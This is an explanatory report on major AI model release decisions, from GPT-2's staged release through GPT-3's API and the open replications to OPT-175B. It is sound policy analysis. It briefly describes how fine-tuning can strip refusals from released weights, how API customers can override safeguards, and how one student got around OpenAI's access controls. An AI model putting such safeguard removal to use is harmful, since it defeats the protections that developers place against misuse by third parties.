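# Major AI model release decisions from GPT-2 to gpt-oss: what was decided, why, and what followed

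## What a developer decides when it releases a language model

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text piece by piece. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. But the finished model is a set of files that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Its developer has to decide who may have those files, who may only use the model remotely, and on what terms.

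For years, AI researchers seldom considered whether to release a model. Their peers expected them to put their software online when they published a paper, and trained models spread as by-products of research. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews to describe the first attempts to depart from that practice. One was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, the first test of staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects between steps.

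### Weights, and what it means to hold them

A trained model consists of code and weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and there are often billions of them. They determine what the model writes in reply to an input. Anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can run the model offline and without the developer's knowledge.

Most people use a language model without having access to its weights. They type into a chat application, or their software sends text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receives text back. The weights stay on the servers, so the developer sees each request and can refuse it.

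Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to alter its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language that no company serves might adapt one to their language. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights.

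A developer can reproduce some of a model's abilities through an API by training another model on its outputs. This method, called distillation, does not require access to the original model's weights.

### The forms of release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats open versus closed as a false dichotomy, and most later writers agree. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Six forms of release matter most for the decisions made since 2019, and they run from the most restricted to the least.

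- **Internal use only.** The developer may announce the model or keep its existence secret. DeepMind announced its Gopher model in this way. Outsiders cannot test the developer's claims, and any samples they see are ones that the developer picked.
- **API access.** Customers use the model through the developer's servers. A chat application is a narrower version of the same arrangement, since its users can do little beyond typing a question and reading the answer.
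- **Gated weights.** The developer sends the files to applicants whom it approves, typically researchers.
- **Open weights under a community licence.** Anyone can download the model, but the developer's own licence adds restrictions to an otherwise wide permission. Meta's Llama licences are the main example.
- **Open weights under a permissive licence.** A standard software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 allows almost any use, including commercial use.
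- **Full release.** The developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

Full release matters most to people who want to do more than adapt a finished model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that wants to rebuild a model with a different mixture of data, change its training objective or try another architecture, none of which is possible with the weights alone.

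What the developer can do after release differs sharply between the forms, and the main break comes where the files leave its servers.

| Form of release | Monitor use | Update the model | Cut off a user | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API access | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes |
| Gated weights | No, though it knows whom it approved | Only for holders who install the update | It can refuse new applicants, but earlier ones keep their files | No |
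| Community licence | No | Only for holders who install the update | Only by legal action over a breach | No |
| Permissive licence | No | Only for holders who install the update | No | No |
| Full release | No | Only for holders who install the update, though outsiders can also retrain the model | No | No |

The "yes" entries for API access need some qualification. A provider can log requests, limit their number and close an account, but it often knows little about the product a customer has built with the API. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can also override its safeguards.

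Gating gives a developer only partial control over who gets the weights. Solaiman points out that researchers share files within their own circles, and that the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved applicant passes the weights on. She still considers gating useful because it makes copies harder to get. The two most closed forms of release also depend on security, since a thief who takes the weights gets everything a public download would have given. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they thought current security might be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

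### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer releases a model for public download, copies end up on machines the developer doesn't know about. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the model from their pages, which stops many casual users. More determined users can look for copies stored or uploaded elsewhere, and nobody can delete them all.

Open-weight models are also harder to correct. When an API provider finds a flaw, it can update the model on its servers for every customer. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. Products built on the old weights keep the flaw until their owners replace the weights.

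Releasing a model's weights affects its safeguards most. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and API providers add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The released weights include the trained refusals but not the filters, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove those refusals, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote that framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. One competent team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, so few other people need the skill to do it themselves.

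The most promising defence meant to survive release is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this prevented hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. It also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

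A developer that keeps a model closed can therefore open it later, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability if they plan to publish its weights, and should consider widening access in steps. Their example is GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered it more broadly and through an API, and published it in full only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that account, so the company is describing its own conduct. This procedure differs from staged release because more people get access over time while the model stays the same.

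A staged release works only if the weights don't leak before the developer releases them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Waiting to release the weights also has drawbacks. While a model stays behind an API, outside researchers cannot examine its internals, and organisations with sensitive data cannot run it on their own premises. For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of allowing these uses may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Irreversibility also protects users. An API customer loses a model when the provider retires it, whereas a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them for as long as it likes. However, the developer may keep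 the next version private or publish it on stricter terms.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, set a stricter test for AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights published on their own fail this test whatever their licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while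 Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed, though these results are not certifications. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that ships the data recipe the definition requires. Some critics want a stricter rule, because the definition lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that for a neural network the training data is the source code.

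### The hardware that a release requires

A free download is of little use to someone whose computer cannot hold it. To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation, or be spread over several. A simple rule gives the amount:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

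Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so OctoCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters, should need about 31 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* measured 29 GB. Quantization, which stores the same weights less precisely, cut this to about 15 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a good gaming card. It also reduces accuracy, usually slightly at 8 bits and less predictably at 4, and often slows output. Long inputs need additional memory.

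By the same rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits, more than a single 80 GB data-centre chip can hold. The strongest open-weight models are even larger. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and the best that runs on one GPU twenty-three points below. People without such hardware can still use a large open-weight model by renting machines or paying a company that hosts it. According to Tse and colleagues, the cost means that the risk of somebody repurposing a frontier model (one at or near the best general capability available at the time) for harm comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

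Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's weights to process each token (a word or a fragment of one). This reduces the arithmetic and makes the model faster. The memory requirement under the rule above stays the same, because the machine has to keep all of the weights ready in case the next token uses different ones.

Training a language model takes far more computing than running it. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The total used in training indicates a model's scale and roughly how much computing an independent group would need to train a similar model if the developer withheld the original.

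### Three questions about every release

For each release decision from GPT-2 onwards, we can ask what reason the developer gave, what people predicted, and what followed.

Developers state their reasons publicly, but their motives often have to be guessed, because one decision can serve several purposes. Solaiman describes a tension between openness, which spreads power beyond a few rich companies, and closedness, which limits harm. She also notes that developers may withhold the details of how they trained a model to prevent misuse, protect intellectual property or stay ahead of competitors. A company that cites safety when it keeps a model behind a paid API may be sincere and also be protecting its revenue. Similarly, a company that says it publishes weights to widen access may also want outside programmers to build on its model rather than a rival's.

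Predictions are easiest to judge against a stated baseline. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger a release adds to society beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By this measure, a model that only provides what people can already get elsewhere adds little risk. The measure's weakness is that it applies to one release at a time, and many small increases can add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable when it happened.

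The consequences of a release are harder to establish than the decision or the reasons for it, and the available evidence depends on the form of release. An API provider has records of how people used its model and can report the abuse it caught. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so a year without reported abuse is weaker evidence that misuse was rare than it would be for an API model. Investigators must rely on indirect signs, such as modified versions that people upload publicly or abuse that providers see on comparable hosted models. Benefits are also hard to trace, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not need to tell anyone.

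## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

OpenAI, a research company that began as a non-profit, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its researchers had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page. In one published sample, OpenAI's staff wrote two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued them as a news report featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz.

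OpenAI estimated in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It was concerned about misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

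The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could train and publish an equivalent model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. OpenAI had not yet set a schedule for releasing the larger versions, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It began to call the policy "staged release" in May.

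### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane interviewed several people at OpenAI, including a senior employee to whom he gave the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron described how worry grew as staff played with the model during 2018. They described it as deep fakes for text and weren't sure how much to fear it. Some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November, and another interviewee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the model had become. He posted samples for his colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, to show that he hadn't picked the best.

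OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report that some of its staff co-wrote, mostly with academics at Oxford and Cambridge, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings, and left the question open. In its charter, published the same year, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. GPT-2 was a chance to practise publishing less. Cameron told Shevlane that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits now, when it would seem like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. He said this in 2020, with some hindsight, but OpenAI had already written in its announcement that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study.

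The third worry was that Google might release a comparable model in the ordinary way. Withholding GPT-2 would then achieve nothing, and OpenAI would lose its chance to frame the debate. In January 2019 Cameron and others read a post by Google researchers that listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of Transformer-XL, a related model design. Cameron expected Google to say little about the risks.

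### Four releases in nine months

In its early posts, OpenAI listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From August it listed the same models at 124, 355 and 774 million, and both sets of figures still appear in writing about GPT-2.

| Date (2019) | Version published | Size as first stated | Released or shared at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
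| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four sizes; the two largest models, to selected partners only |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that took, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that releasing the 355-million-parameter model would add little danger because many groups could already train one as capable.

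OpenAI wanted outside evidence on the larger models. It gave four universities and institutes access under an agreement that barred them from sharing the model or using it outside the agreed project. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked on fine-tuned versions of the model. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied propaganda, which had worried OpenAI most.

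At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked members of the public to judge articles written by GPT-2. In an early round, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, yet it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

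The Cornell researchers later scored each size for credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. OpenAI took the small 0.19-point gap between the two largest as a reason to publish the last model. This was reasonable given that the 774-million model was already public, but the survey measured whether readers believed a passage and didn't address OpenAI's original fear about cost and volume. A model that produces usable text in fewer attempts makes a campaign cheaper even if readers find the selected articles no more convincing.

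The Middlebury researchers, who study terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automatic detectors identified this text poorly, though the researchers thought detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that this misuse was possible, but did not measure whether extremists wanted the tool or would gain from using it instead of writing their own material.

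OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning a separate language model to distinguish GPT-2's writing from web pages written by people. It recognised about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2. OpenAI said this was too low for a detector to be used alone, having estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website screens a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

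Detection was also likely to get harder, because text from larger models was more difficult to classify and fine-tuning lowered accuracy further. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, accepting that people trying to evade detection could test their text against it.

### The replications

A staged release delays access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, meaning they had independently trained a similar model. Most of these groups kept their models private.

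A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a language model trained on news articles, in late May after about two months of work. Users could steer it with a headline and a web address. Participants in the team's experiment rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The researchers also turned the model into a detector of its own output, which they argued was the best defence against it. At first they held back the largest generator, as OpenAI had done, but they released the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google. The team published the largest version in September.

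OpenAI cited Grover as a sign that laboratories could coordinate, but Zellers thought that not releasing the model was the greatest danger, because researchers could not then prepare for an adversary building a better one.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free use of its AI chips, which he later estimated was worth about $43,000. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed, and he told Shevlane that putting it off limits had made it more tempting to copy.

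Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy on Skype and explained the possible misuses in more detail, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards release. Then a researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Buck argued that the important thing was for AI researchers to get used to letting a cautious colleague take time. Leahy immediately changed his mind because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

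His model turned out to be weaker than he had thought. With OpenAI's help he measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. He reported in an *Addendum* that GPT-2 scored 8.63 on the LAMBADA test and his model 109.47. On Penn Tree Bank, a set of newspaper text, the scores were 36.51 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was as good at generating text as even OpenAI's smallest. He still kept it private, partly because somebody might have used it to build a better one more quickly.

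The first public equivalent of the full GPT-2 came on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests. They published the weights, arguing that secrecy protected nobody because so many other people could replicate the model.

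Gokaslan later told Shevlane that the project had used about $500,000 of free computing from Google. The students trained ten models, and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could do the project for under $10,000 in a little over a month. Google had a commercial reason to help, since researchers who built large models on its chips were likely to keep using them.

The students' dataset, a recreation of one that OpenAI had never published, stayed in use longer than their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in February.

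In September 2019 researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and listed harmful purposes for which people should not use it. They acknowledged that the list had no legal force.

### How much time the policy bought

Shevlane estimates that it took about 4 to 7 months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and he calls the policy a partial success. His estimate doesn't measure the effect of OpenAI's decision, because nobody knows when another group would have published such a model if OpenAI had never raised the alarm. Other groups might have taken longer without OpenAI's paper and code, and Leahy might not have tried at all without the publicity.

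Several companies held back their own models. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect. NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published only the code. In early 2020, Microsoft kept a 17-billion-parameter model private, and Google did the same with a 2.6-billion-parameter model.

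Shevlane thinks companies found this easier than universities because managers can block a publication, while nobody has that power over hundreds of separate university groups. The companies' reasons were mixed, though. Cameron told him that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind the decisions at Google and Microsoft.

### What the critics said

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. GPT-2 had lowered the record perplexity on one standard test, predicting the words of Wikipedia articles, from 18.3 to 17.48, and one critic mocked the idea that such a small improvement had made the technology dangerous. The test scores did not measure the quality of GPT-2's long passages, which was what had alarmed OpenAI's staff. Other researchers resented that journalists had seen the model before scientists did. Shevlane points out that a laboratory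 cannot warn people about a new ability without also claiming credit for it, so such a warning will tend to look like marketing whatever the motive.

A more damaging complaint was that secrecy obstructed defensive research. When Zellers and his colleagues sought access, OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or control over sampling, the method by which a program picks each word from the model's predictions. OpenAI's method chose only among the most likely words, which leaves a pattern that detectors spot easily, and the team wanted to study text that was harder to detect. They built Grover instead. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained it. OpenAI's tight control over researchers' access therefore helped produce the public copies that the policy was meant to delay.

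Publishing everything would not necessarily have been safer. Detecting machine-written text protects people only if websites pay to run the detectors and readers care about the result, and detection may stop working as machine text comes closer to human writing. An interviewee at a large academic laboratory compared the argument for full release to hoping that wide access to early nuclear technology would have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. Giving the weights to more researchers under contract would have answered much of the complaint, with some risk of a leak.

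Finally, critics called the staged release futile. A New York University professor told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, did replicate GPT-2, but no comparable public model appeared for six months, and Leahy's failed attempt suggests that copying a model from a paper was harder than it looked.

Defenders of the policy could concede most of this. Buck's argument to Leahy depended only on whether AI researchers would learn to hold back when a model really was dangerous, so it could hold even if GPT-2 was not dangerous and the delay was short. OpenAI reasoned similarly in November, when it completed the staged release to give other developers a full example of one, even though larger models were already available. The weakness of this defence is that people who follow a norm out of courtesy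 or fear of bad publicity may abandon it once they can make money by breaking it.

### The search for misuse

When OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. Shevlane describes OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), as cautiously optimistic, since the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms.

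OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined group could train its own model. It also published the finding on the day it released the largest model, so the finding covered only the three smaller versions, almost eleven weeks of OpenGPT-2 and a shorter period of CTRL. The finding could mean that the model was too weak to be worth abusing, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the abuse.

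OpenAI had no records of how people used the downloaded weights, so it could not narrow this down later. It sold access to the next model, GPT-3, through an API and did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

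## GPT-3's API, open replications and research-only models, 2020–2022

GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2. Its biggest version had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Shevlane cites estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train it, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. GPT-2 often needed fine-tuning before it did a particular task well, but the extra scale let users show GPT-3 a task in a prompt, the text they typed into the model. If a user typed "sea otter" and its French translation, followed by "cheese", GPT-3 would supply "fromage". Customers who can get a task done with a prompt have less need for the weights, which made selling remote access more practical than it would have been a year earlier.

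OpenAI finished GPT-3 some months before it published the paper in May 2020. Cameron, the pseudonymous employee, told Shevlane that staff delayed the paper out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person), then made it long and dull to avoid attention. GPT-3 drew attention anyway after 11 June, when the company announced an API, its first commercial product. Early customers posted demonstrations of the model writing working code, and Google searches for it peaked in the week of 19 July.

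### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations other than big companies could run them, so an API would serve small businesses better than a download. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. The company considered it "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish a model and find out later that people were using it for harm.

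The point about size was sound. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3's weights would fill 350 GB of memory, and Connor Leahy estimated that the hardware to run such a model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the reasons all favoured the same product, so it is impossible to tell from the announcement which one was decisive. According to Cameron, the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more staff try the model. Staff soon realised that it might sell, and OpenAI had an incentive to make money because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019. Shevlane accepts that OpenAI may have developed the API mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

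In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to use GPT-3 in its own products and services. OpenAI said the deal would not affect API customers, but only Microsoft gained rights to the underlying model. A developer worried about misuse could reasonably give one large partner more access than the public, but the exclusivity served a commercial purpose by protecting Microsoft from competitors.

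### How OpenAI reviewed and monitored its customers

OpenAI opened the API as a private test with a waiting list. By early 2022 anyone in an approved country could sign up, and the largest model cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens.

Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the product was, how the customer would deal with misuse and how open-ended the product was. A product that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt would have opened the model to people OpenAI had never vetted. Customers could reduce that risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the topics. OpenAI's guidelines ruled out political and adult products, and uses in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks.

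After a launch, OpenAI staff sometimes asked the customer for a test account and tried the product themselves. They could not read all of GPT-3's output, which averaged 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021. OpenAI therefore built classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, including one for political content. It also set usage quotas and by default showed customers only the five most likely next tokens. Shevlane presumes that OpenAI chose the token limit to hinder distillation.

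AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, used GPT-3 to continue the player's story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, got around OpenAI's controls in the summer of 2020. He had no account, so he asked a PhD student to run his prompts. For about two weeks he published roughly one GPT-3 self-help post a day without disclosing that a machine had written it, and one reached the top of the Hacker News forum. He stopped voluntarily. The posts themselves were harmless, and OpenAI could not detect the deception from the text passing through its servers because it depended on where he published them.

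The API partly addressed the complaint that OpenAI had shut researchers out of GPT-2. Academics could test GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI produced early results. By September 2020, however, OpenAI had admitted very few of the tens of thousands of people who had applied to its academic programme.

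Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel copied the arrangement, training similar models, selling access through APIs and adopting similar rules. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where the company's own name linked to OpenAI's charter.

### EleutherAI's attempt to reproduce GPT-3

Leahy, who had kept his GPT-2 copy private, now set out to build and publish an equivalent of GPT-3. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord group that became EleutherAI. The members were volunteers, and EleutherAI said a year later that they hadn't expected to get very far.

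OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own. Their dataset, the Pile, contained more than 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, program code and subtitles. They published a paper about it on 1 January 2021. Leahy still had free access to Google's AI chips through the programme he had used for GPT-2.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | How many times larger GPT-3 was | Source of computing |
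|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 135 and 65 | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 29 | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | 9 | CoreWeave |

Google could not lend EleutherAI enough chips for a model of GPT-3's full size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on one. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered its graphics chips free of charge. In return, EleutherAI would test the hardware, thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights and distil the model into a smaller one that was easier to run. According to EleutherAI, CoreWeave also liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed delivery of the machines.

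The group finally trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 chips and released it under a permissive licence. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) described it as, to their knowledge, the largest model of its type with public weights. They also released copies saved at regular intervals during training so that others could study how a model learns.

Size gives only a rough idea of how far these models fell short. GPT-J performed about as well as a smaller version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Black and colleagues found that including five worked examples in the prompt improved GPT-NeoX-20B's results far more than those of similarly sized GPT-3 models. Their own tests of GPT-3 illustrated why they wanted public weights. They could afford only prompts with no examples, and they had to estimate the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API because OpenAI had not confirmed them.

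### EleutherAI's case for publishing

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that safety researchers needed to examine large models directly, including their internals, before models became truly dangerous. GPT-3 had been used without causing a catastrophe, so the group considered models of that scale safe enough to study. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what one might do.

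EleutherAI also thought that withholding GPT-3 achieved little. OpenAI's paper had already shown that a simple method worked if one spent enough on scale, and the group believed that nearly all the harm would come from a few well-funded actors, who could train their own models. It also thought that language models only added to a problem that troll farms and recommendation algorithms had already created, and that hiding the models would not fix it. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, Leahy predicted that convincing machine-made content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released anything.

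EleutherAI was right about well-funded actors, as Microsoft and NVIDIA together, DeepMind, Huawei and a South Korean company all trained models comparable to GPT-3 or larger. But it was too optimistic in suggesting that if volunteers could build such a model, almost anyone could. After 19 months, with free hardware from two companies, its best model was one-ninth of GPT-3's size. Leahy said that GPT-2 fitted on one chip, but a model of GPT-3's size has to run across many machines at once, which takes several skilled engineers. Most of the companies that could train such models kept their largest ones private or sold access, so a spammer without money still could not download a model like GPT-3. Whether that mattered depends on whether such people do little of the damage, as EleutherAI assumed without giving data.

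In his newsletter in March 2021, Jack Clark, the former head of OpenAI's policy team, criticised Google for helping EleutherAI. He wrote that the company publicised its principles of responsible AI while enabling the release of ethically difficult models through a process that "lets it sidestep accountability". An EleutherAI member replied that the person running Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

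By July 2021 EleutherAI reported more than 100,000 downloads of the models from Hugging Face. In a later history, it wrote that it had received no serious requests for the copies saved during training. It had more success in December 2022 with Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for the same kind of study. Two papers cited Pythia within a week.

### OPT-175B

On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3. Anyone could download smaller versions of up to 30 billion parameters, and Meta soon added one with 66 billion. People had to apply for access to the full model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Meta released the models for the same main reason as EleutherAI, that outsiders could not study or improve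 models they could not examine, but it restricted access to the full model to prevent misuse.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed only non-commercial research. It banned military, surveillance and biometric uses, and Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice. Access to OPT-175B required a request. A month earlier, Black and colleagues had listed models "available only upon request" among those that outsiders could not freely use.

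Meta was unusually open about how it had made the model. Along with the code, it published the logbook in which engineers recorded problems day by day. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that they trained the model on 992 chips, restarted training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures, and took more than 100 machines out of service. When training became unstable, they lowered the rate at which the model learned and resumed from an earlier copy. EleutherAI's volunteers had met similar problems, and the published logbook let the next team see how much staff time training at this scale took.

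OPT-175B was the first GPT-3-sized replication available outside its developer. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks when neither model was given examples, but fell behind on average when both were. It showed slightly more stereotypical bias, scoring 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2 on a test where higher is worse. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to differences in training data, which for OPT included unmoderated Reddit discussions.

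By 26 July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had approved 668 in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) explains that staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with publications, a matching institutional email address and a detailed research plan. These rules made impersonation harder but also favoured established researchers over hobbyists like those who had founded EleutherAI.

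### BLOOM and its list of forbidden uses

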